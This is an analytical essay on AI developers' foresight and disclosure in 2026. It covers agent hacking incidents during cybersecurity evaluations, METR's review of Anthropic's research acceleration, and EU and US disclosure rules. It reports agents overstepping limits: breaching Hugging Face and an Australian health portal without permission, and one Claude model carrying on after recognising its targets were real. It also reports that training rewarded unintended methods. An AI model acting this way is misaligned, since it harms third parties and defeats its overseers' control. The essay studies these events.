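However, some people at OpenAI had already seen part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. The company had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant, just as the public can overlook a published test score.

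Anthropic found three incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations because OpenAI had disclosed one. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and had found all three by the next day. The earliest was from April. Anthropic was able to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

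Anthropic had records of the earliest incident for about three months before anyone there understood them. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. If its staff had read 1,000 of those runs at random, they would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

Anthropic began contacting the affected organisations three days after it found the incidents. OpenAI was much slower to report the Medicare incident, in which an agent assigned to research public spending on medicine for an internal test obtained non-public files from a government statistics website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions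 of runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to report it by email, to an address for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that.

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to 18 July, but the tabled documents date it to 19 June, and other news reports also give June. OpenAI said there was no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, it attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the delay unacceptable and, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), also wanted to know why the government's own systems hadn't detected the access.

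In another case, OpenAI evidently knew of what it called the "wiki incident" but discussed it publicly only after Reuters had reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* says the company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces OpenAI's defence that it had considered the case similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already published, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting them.

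### What models can do and what they will do

These incidents don't show that the companies had misjudged their models' skill. OpenAI had been planning since December 2025 as though each new model could rate High in hacking, and the Hugging Face attack began during tests of that ability. The company expected its agents to be good at breaking into computers but didn't expect them to break into Hugging Face's.

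A capability test usually measures what a model can do when asked. Whether it will do the same thing unasked depends on its training, its instructions and how it interprets its situation. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, made this distinction when he compared the Medicare data to something behind a fence. He said the fence wasn't particularly high, but the agent "wasn't asked to" climb it, and "that's our concern here."

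According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) as of security. It also found that in some training runs it had rewarded agents for reaching their goals by unintended methods, which may have strengthened their habit of doing so. OpenAI therefore probably helped produce the behaviour that surprised it.

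Anthropic judged its own incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had used only basic techniques. They had been attacking what they took to be a simulation, because their instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. But the three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on.
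- Claude Mythos 5 suspected as much, then talked itself back into believing that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model, the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic found the last result encouraging but cautioned that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison. It also said that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. So even on Anthropic's account, its test set-up only partly explains what happened.

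Surprises about behaviour are also more likely because companies run their agents so many times. Behaviour too rare to show up in a small test can still occur repeatedly over billions of runs, so a developer could know exactly how skilled its model was and still be surprised by what it did.

Skill and conduct are sometimes hard to separate. Completing an entire intrusion without help takes skill as well as inclination, and Hugging Face said that it had never handled anything like it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) states that the hacking abilities of frontier models are catching top researchers off guard. That is a reporter's generalisation, and the researchers were surprised partly because the models had used those abilities outside the test.

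### Reports of shock inside the companies

The clearest recent claim that insiders were surprised by what their systems could do comes from Axios. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that recent breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic had "shocked researchers". It cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models had advanced rapidly in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research, and had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

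Some of this has outside support. OpenAI has published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. These examples show that the models are strong, but not what the companies' researchers had expected.

The article gives little evidence on that point. "Shocked" is the reporter's summary, and the article doesn't name a shocked researcher, cite an earlier forecast or give a count of how many people felt that way. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies. Researchers who had expected the breakthroughs would also have had less reason to talk to a journalist about them. Two dozen sources are enough to show that there is serious worry inside these companies, but not that the typical researcher failed to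 see the advances coming.

Some of the sources believed that the problem of control could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, confirmed or denied that staff had been shocked.

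IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to shift in June, as models became more persistent and did better in internal tests. The article describes this as his personal impression. If he is right, the reaction took about five months to reach the press in this form, so insiders already knew about at least some of what looked like sudden alarm in November.

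### Reasons to claim surprise or foresight

People inside AI companies have several reasons to misstate what they expected. Saying they foresaw a result makes their company look like a good investment. Professing surprise can excuse a mistake, and it can also help advertise a product, because one that surprises its own makers sounds impressive.

OpenAI was raising money when it launched ChatGPT, and Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the funding round with the release date. He reported a valuation of $29 billion and an investment from Microsoft of up to $10 billion. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence. Its claim to have been surprised by the response is still fairly credible, because it doesn't depend on the executives' word alone. The testers had been unimpressed, the staff had bet too low, and some safety employees didn't even notice the launch. Altman also told investors in January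 2023 that the technology was "impressive but not robust", which seems unlikely if he was trying to raise the valuation.

Altman's later remarks are harder to judge. In September 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, he said that models were becoming "superhuman" at some things and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", as quoted in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. Brockman said that people might eventually see Astra as the start of artificial general intelligence. Together, the remarks make Astra sound mysterious and historic. Altman may well have meant what he said, but he would have had reason to say it even if he didn't.

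Critics have long been suspicious of developers' claims about AI, but doubts about motive don't settle whether the claims are true. In 2023 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, dismissed the idea of artificial general intelligence with "it's not a thing". Mythos Preview did find the FreeBSD flaw that the flyingpenguin blog had doubted, although the blog had called the claims about the model a marketing trick.

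Employees have money at stake too. More than 600 current and former OpenAI workers sold $6.6 billion of company stock in October 2025, according to Tech Brew. Investors could take an anonymous warning that a model is too powerful to release as evidence that the company has a very powerful model. But the same warning could delay the products that the value of employees' remaining shares depends on. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price on the morning the Axios article appeared, though the drop may have had other causes. Some employees also told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which would be a strange thing to say if they were trying to promote the company.

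For the 2026 incidents, the more likely motive for claiming surprise is to soften blame. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Australia was considering whether the Medicare access was a crime. A company facing such inquiries would naturally stress that its models "took actions we did not intend", whether or not anyone there had foreseen the danger.

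The weight of a company's statement about being surprised depends on how much likelier the company is to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a company would claim surprise 80% of the time when it was surprised and 60% of the time when it wasn't. Someone who thought the two equally likely should move only from 50% to 57% on hearing the claim. Now suppose the company admits that staff saw a warning and dismissed it, which it would do 30% of the time if this were true and 3% of the time if it were false. The same person should move from 50% to 91%. These figures are invented, but they show why an admission that makes a company look bad deserves more trust than a claim that suits it.

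By that standard, OpenAI's account of the missed signals in May and June is the most credible part of its report, because it gives investigators evidence that the company could have acted sooner. Anthropic deserves similar credit for reporting breaches that the victims hadn't noticed. Its list of how its own incidents differed from OpenAI's deserves less credit, because every difference makes Anthropic look better.

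The anonymous employees have good reason to withhold their names if they might lose their jobs. Several politicians found the Axios report credible enough to act on. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to put off action until the following year, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly. Public testimony would make the employees' claims much easier to test, especially if they could produce something they had written before the breakthroughs. Noam Brown's story of the refused Olympiad bet would likewise be stronger with a message from May 2025 to support it.

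## What an outside reviewer found inside Anthropic

Readers can't check what anonymous employees say against a company's records. In 2026, though, Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, study many of its records. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from the company's use of AI in its own research. The answer affects how often outsiders will be surprised, though METR wasn't asking whether Anthropic had foreseen any particular ability. If a developer's pace doubles without the public knowing, people who extend the old trend will underestimate each new model, even if they read every announcement.

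### What METR could see

METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October. According to its summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures on training computation, staff surveys and forecasts of a future model's results. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

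*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. METR's staff therefore examined Anthropic's figures without rerunning the tests, whereas AISI had tested Mythos Preview on its own simulated networks. METR might not have noticed if Anthropic had scored a model incorrectly.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, though AI companies give it model access and tokens.

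### About twice the old pace

METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general index on which Mythos Preview had stood out in April. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale, even when different models have taken different tests. In the simplest form of the theory, a model of ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $b$ with probability

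$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73%. But for a model that already succeeds 98% of the time, another unit raises the score only to about 99.3%. Easy tests are therefore little help in measuring a strong model, and its position on the scale depends on a few hard ones. Anthropic's version of the scale covers about 300 models.

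METR found that the index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR placed unreleased models on the timeline by the date each became available to most employees.

That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate probably varies this much because a model that solves nearly every task could be slightly or greatly better than its predecessor, depending on how hard the remaining tasks are.

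The ratio also depends on how fast Anthropic was progressing before late 2025. METR acknowledged that this earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. For example, if a company normally gains 12 points a year, but gained only 10 a year in the earlier period and now gains 19, its current pace is 1.9 times that of the earlier period but only about 1.6 times its normal pace.

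METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. The evidence for faster progress is weaker on tasks like choosing which experiment to run next.

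### What the unreleased models added

The public already knew about one of the unreleased models. Anthropic described a "Model 2", which it did not plan to release, in its August 2026 risk report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR identified two more. Training finished in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3 and September to October for Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

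Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the strongest model it offered at the time. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 led by only 1.5 points on the general index, about a month's progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects Anthropic built Model 2 mainly for internal work. If so, the index understates the ability that matters most for speeding up research.

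Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Over a year, the difference is 0.2 years of progress at the old pace, or about 2.4 months. That is part of what outsiders were missing, and the full gap would be larger if the 1.7 already reflected some unreleased models. Both figures are within METR's margin of error.

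The newer models mattered more for judging the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single leap and progress had otherwise continued at the old rate. As a hypothetical example, an index that normally rises one point a month could gain five extra points from one model in month four and then return to its old pace, or it could rise 1.9 points a month from the start.

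| Months after the change | Total gain with one leap | Total gain with a faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| 9 | 14.0 | 17.1 |
| 12 | 17.0 | 22.8 |

The two explanations predict nearly the same score at six months but differ by almost six points by twelve months, so it takes the latest models to distinguish them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had those models and the public didn't. Based on those models, METR found a lasting change of pace more plausible than a one-time jump.

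### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. By October 2026, it roughly judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors) adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted.

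The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company wouldn't be progressing 12 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier essay that estimated a speed-up of only 1.2, explains why. Engineering is only part of research work, and research also needs computation for experiments. Better algorithms also account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress,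 and the rest comes from more training computation and data.

If staff produce four times as much research work with the same computation for experiments, and algorithmic progress rises with the square root of that work, algorithms improve twice as fast. If algorithms account for 70% of overall progress and the other 30% continues as before, the company's overall progress is 1.7 times as fast. The square root is an assumption, but any similar rule would turn a large gain in personal productivity into a modest gain for the company.

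The 80% figure also complicates any comparison with a factor of two. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be moving at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI multiplies its speed by about 1.7. The true multiple is probably higher because the old period already included some help from AI, but an observer could accept all of METR's figures and still doubt that AI alone had doubled the pace.

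### Two versions of the August report

This matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about that point. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading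 indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's public sentence matched its best guess, and it also told the public that it saw signs of acceleration. It didn't say how close to the threshold it thought it might be. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a company's estimate is 1.9 with a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about 37%, and an official who reads "not yet" would probably assume something much lower. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would reduce the chance somewhat, but not enough to ignore it.

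Outsiders usually have to infer a company's expectations from dates and leaks, but METR could compare Anthropic's internal writing with what the company said publicly about the same models. METR's findings are therefore unusually strong evidence that a developer held an expectation it did not disclose. That expectation was about the pace of research, not any single ability.

The report was also out of date when Anthropic published it in mid-August, because it covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not. In a May review, METR (2026) had already written that the previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR considered that report's staff survey weak evidence, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could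 speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

### Forecasts and open questions

METR says the data it received included Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Readers don't have the figures, so they won't be able to compare them with the model's results.

METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, computation or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. It nevertheless saw a significant risk that progress would accelerate further.

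uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. METR may have underestimated the speed-up because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes lagged behind models' practical effects. It may have overestimated it by giving too little weight to causes other than AI, or because the index favours tasks that are easy to check.

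Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to combine the evidence, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. More data from inside the company therefore narrowed the range of reasonable opinions but did not settle the question, even among people who had seen nearly all of it.

### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admitted that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

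Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR was worried about. He said Anthropic was still assessing this trade-off.

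The argument for redaction is reasonable for findings rivals could use, such as a new training method. The finding that developers should train on more data was once a valuable secret of this kind. The argument is harder to accept for conclusions about how long progress can continue, which governments need for planning. Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and would have preferred fewer redactions in general. He still praised the company for allowing the investigation, and thought the report was worth having even with the redactions.

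He also backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that lawmakers could read the full report without competitors seeing it. Brinsa was more critical. He argued that once a model helps build its successor, delaying disclosure uses up the time in which outsiders could intervene.

### Who was surprised

Many informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. METR's staff had thought a substantial acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and AI progress depends on growth in computation, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably to produce one. Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the password-locked models, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. 80,000 Hours reported that some experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off changed their minds after reading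 the report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

Some of the evidence was already public. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and doubling one person's output doesn't double the company's progress. Still, he reached this result without access to any unreleased model.

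Other public signals were more ambiguous. In spring 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten. Combined growth would therefore speed up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose, even if neither company grew any faster.

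Outsiders thus missed the acceleration partly because they overlooked public evidence and partly because Anthropic had not disclosed the rest. A careful reader could have put the speed-up above a factor of 1.5 by late September, but only people inside Anthropic knew the newest models' scores and the company's view that the speed-up might already have passed a factor of two. Anthropic was probably the least surprised. McCandlish said it had approached METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He said this afterwards, but the company had invited the reviewers before they could find anything.

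### What Anthropic said next

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. Anthropic disclosed part of this sooner, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Zinner reports that Anthropic first amended the prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic filed a second amendment stating that it had met the threshold.

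Anthropic based that decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Someone who read only the system card would have learned much less about what Anthropic expected.

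A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the filing deserves more trust than an ordinary announcement, but outsiders still can't check the forecasts behind it. They have the same problem with the measures that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. The company would delay pretraining its next model from November to January and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The evaluators that the company has promised to embed might provide independent confirmation, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

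## What disclosure rules reveal, and what they cannot

Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and only Anthropic knows when its next training run was originally due to start. Disclosure laws give developers less control over what becomes public. Most of the deadlines in these laws are counted from a release or from the day a company learns something. The laws can therefore shorten the time between a developer's discovery and an outsider's, but they can't make the developer discover anything sooner.

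The table lists the main duties in force at the end of 2026, along with New York's, which begin on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What the developer must tell | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | That a model has crossed, or will cross, the line for "systemic risk" | European Commission | Two weeks after the company knows |
| EU Code of Practice, safety framework | Risk tiers, planned safeguards, estimates of when the company will reach a higher tier | EU AI Office | Five business days after the company approves it |
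| EU Code of Practice, Model Report | Test results, uses of the model, plans for the next six months | EU AI Office | Release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| EU Code of Practice, serious incidents | What happened and the model's part in it | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of the model's involvement |
| California SB 53, transparency report | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk | The public | Release to third parties |
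| California SB 53, internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or another schedule the company sets |
| California SB 53, critical safety incidents | What happened and why it qualifies | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York RAISE Act, safety incidents | What happened | New York State | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |

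### The European rules

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk" (the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm). The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Under the law as of July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met".

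Before training starts, a developer can usually work out how much computation it will use. In a hypothetical run, 10,000 chips each performing $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would perform about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ in 60 days. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the duty extends to the planning phase because a company has to allocate the computation in advance.

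This is the earliest warning that any rule in the table provides, but it contains very little. The company has to show that the model meets the condition, which it can do with a figure for computation, but it doesn't have to predict what the model will be able to do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training computation "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

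Officials get more detail through a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has refused. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, each signatory writes a framework that divides serious risks into tiers based on what a model can do. The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

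California's law contains no such request for a forecast. *Safety & Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from METR, shows how a company might comply with the EU request, with estimates for hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An entry might give a 30% chance of reaching the next hacking tier by the end of one year and a 70% chance by the end of the next. If a company takes the request seriously, the AI Office, the Commission body that receives the framework, will learn what insiders expect before they have a model to test.

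The request covers only dates that a company can "reasonably foresee" and only abilities for which the company has defined a tier, so a developer that expected a breakthrough in mathematics would not have to mention it. Signatories may also use forecasts they produce jointly. If they all submit the same estimate, the AI Office will learn little about any one company.

The Model Report contains firmer evidence. It must include all test results relevant to the risks, an explanation of how testers brought out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must also describe how it has used the model, including to develop other models, and how the abilities of its models may differ over the next six months. It can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires. According to CSET, a policy research centre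 at Georgetown University, the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

The public gets less information, because companies publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The rules may not cover a model that never leaves the company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. It is unclear whether this includes a model that a company uses only to help train the next one.

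### The American rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a report on each new model before or when they "deploy" it, defined in the law as making it available to a third party for use. Giving a model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment.

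Under SB 53, companies report on internal use separately, in confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The wording narrows this duty. A company has to summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and it can propose another reasonable schedule instead of reporting every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An ability that nobody could have foreseen falls outside that definition until someone notices it.

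The law also leaves the content of disclosures largely to developers. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for them and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy group's paper, argues that transparency alone is insufficient, though it credits the law with holding companies to their own commitments.

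Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who notices an unexpected ability in a training run may not qualify. All employees keep their existing right to report violations of the law, but an unexpected ability need not involve one.

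New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits. An auditor with access to company records can compare them with the company's public statements, but a state office that receives only the company's summaries cannot.

The federal government once had a broader rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report, on an ongoing basis, any plans to train models above $10^{26}$ operations, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests, whether or not they intended to release the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If it had still applied in 2026, federal officials would have been entitled to ask about unreleased models that the public learned of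 only through leaks and risk reports.

### Voluntary commitments

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. It may still produce useful information if the auditors can examine unreleased models and report to someone other than the company that hired them.

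OpenAI has said it will match Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators. An embedded evaluator could learn of an ability on the same day as the staff. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that evaluators' right to publish will matter as much as their access if the public is to learn of it too.

Pachocki's proposal would make a different kind of information public. He wants common limits on AI development, tied to the loss that companies measure on held-out text. A developer can measure the loss during pretraining, before it has finished testing the model's abilities, so a published figure could give earlier notice than a system card. But OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will appear at the next range of losses, and the loss doesn't measure what reasoning training adds, so the public would be about as uncertain as OpenAI about what the figure meant.

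### GPT-4 under today's rules

One way to judge these rules is to apply them to models whose dates are already known. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in about August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It has never published how much computation the training took, but outside estimates put the total at around $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is above the European threshold but well below the American ones, so neither SB 53 nor Biden's order would have covered GPT-4.

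Before pretraining ended, at least seven months before the public heard about the model, the European Commission would have learned that a very large model was coming, but not that it would pass the bar exam. OpenAI would then have had four weeks to complete its safety framework, including estimates of when its models would reach higher risk tiers.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's ability to write short Python programs, which is not a risk tier, so it could have kept the forecast private. The Model Report would have described GPT-4's abilities, but the company could have submitted it on the day of the release. The European rules would therefore have given officials several months' notice of the model but almost no notice of the abilities that surprised people.

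### Claude Mythos Preview under today's rules

California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The public learned of the model 42 days later. If a company sends state officials a routine summary every 91 days, on dates unrelated to its work on models, there is a 46% chance that they receive one within any given 42 days.

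The contents of the filing would also have depended on its timing. A summary filed at the end of February could have mentioned that the model was generally very strong, but not that it could write exploits, because Anthropic's security tests began in early March. A summary filed on 31 March could have included the exploits, a week before the announcement. Either would have gone to a few officials with "a specific need to know" and been exempt from the state's public records law.

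Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and its Model Report to the EU's AI Office was supposed to describe how more advanced models might differ over the next six months. The AI Office could therefore have had a general hint roughly two months before Mythos Preview was announced. The hint probably did not concern exploits, because Anthropic's previous models almost never managed to write them. The report on Mythos Preview would have been due when Anthropic gave the model to its partners, if that counted as placing it on the EU market. With the permitted extension, the full report could have arrived three weeks after the public announcement.

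These rules would have given officials at most a modest head start. Anthropic published detailed results the day it gave partners access, so the public would have learned nothing sooner.

### The 2026 agent incidents under today's rules

The Code of Practice gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. SB 53 allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The next table assumes that each incident would have qualified under both.

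| Incident | Developer learned | European deadline | Californian deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 20 July | 25 July | 4 August | OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | 24 July | 29 July | 8 August | Anthropic contacted victims from 27 July and told the public on 30 July |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | By 12 August | 17 August | 27 August | OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September |

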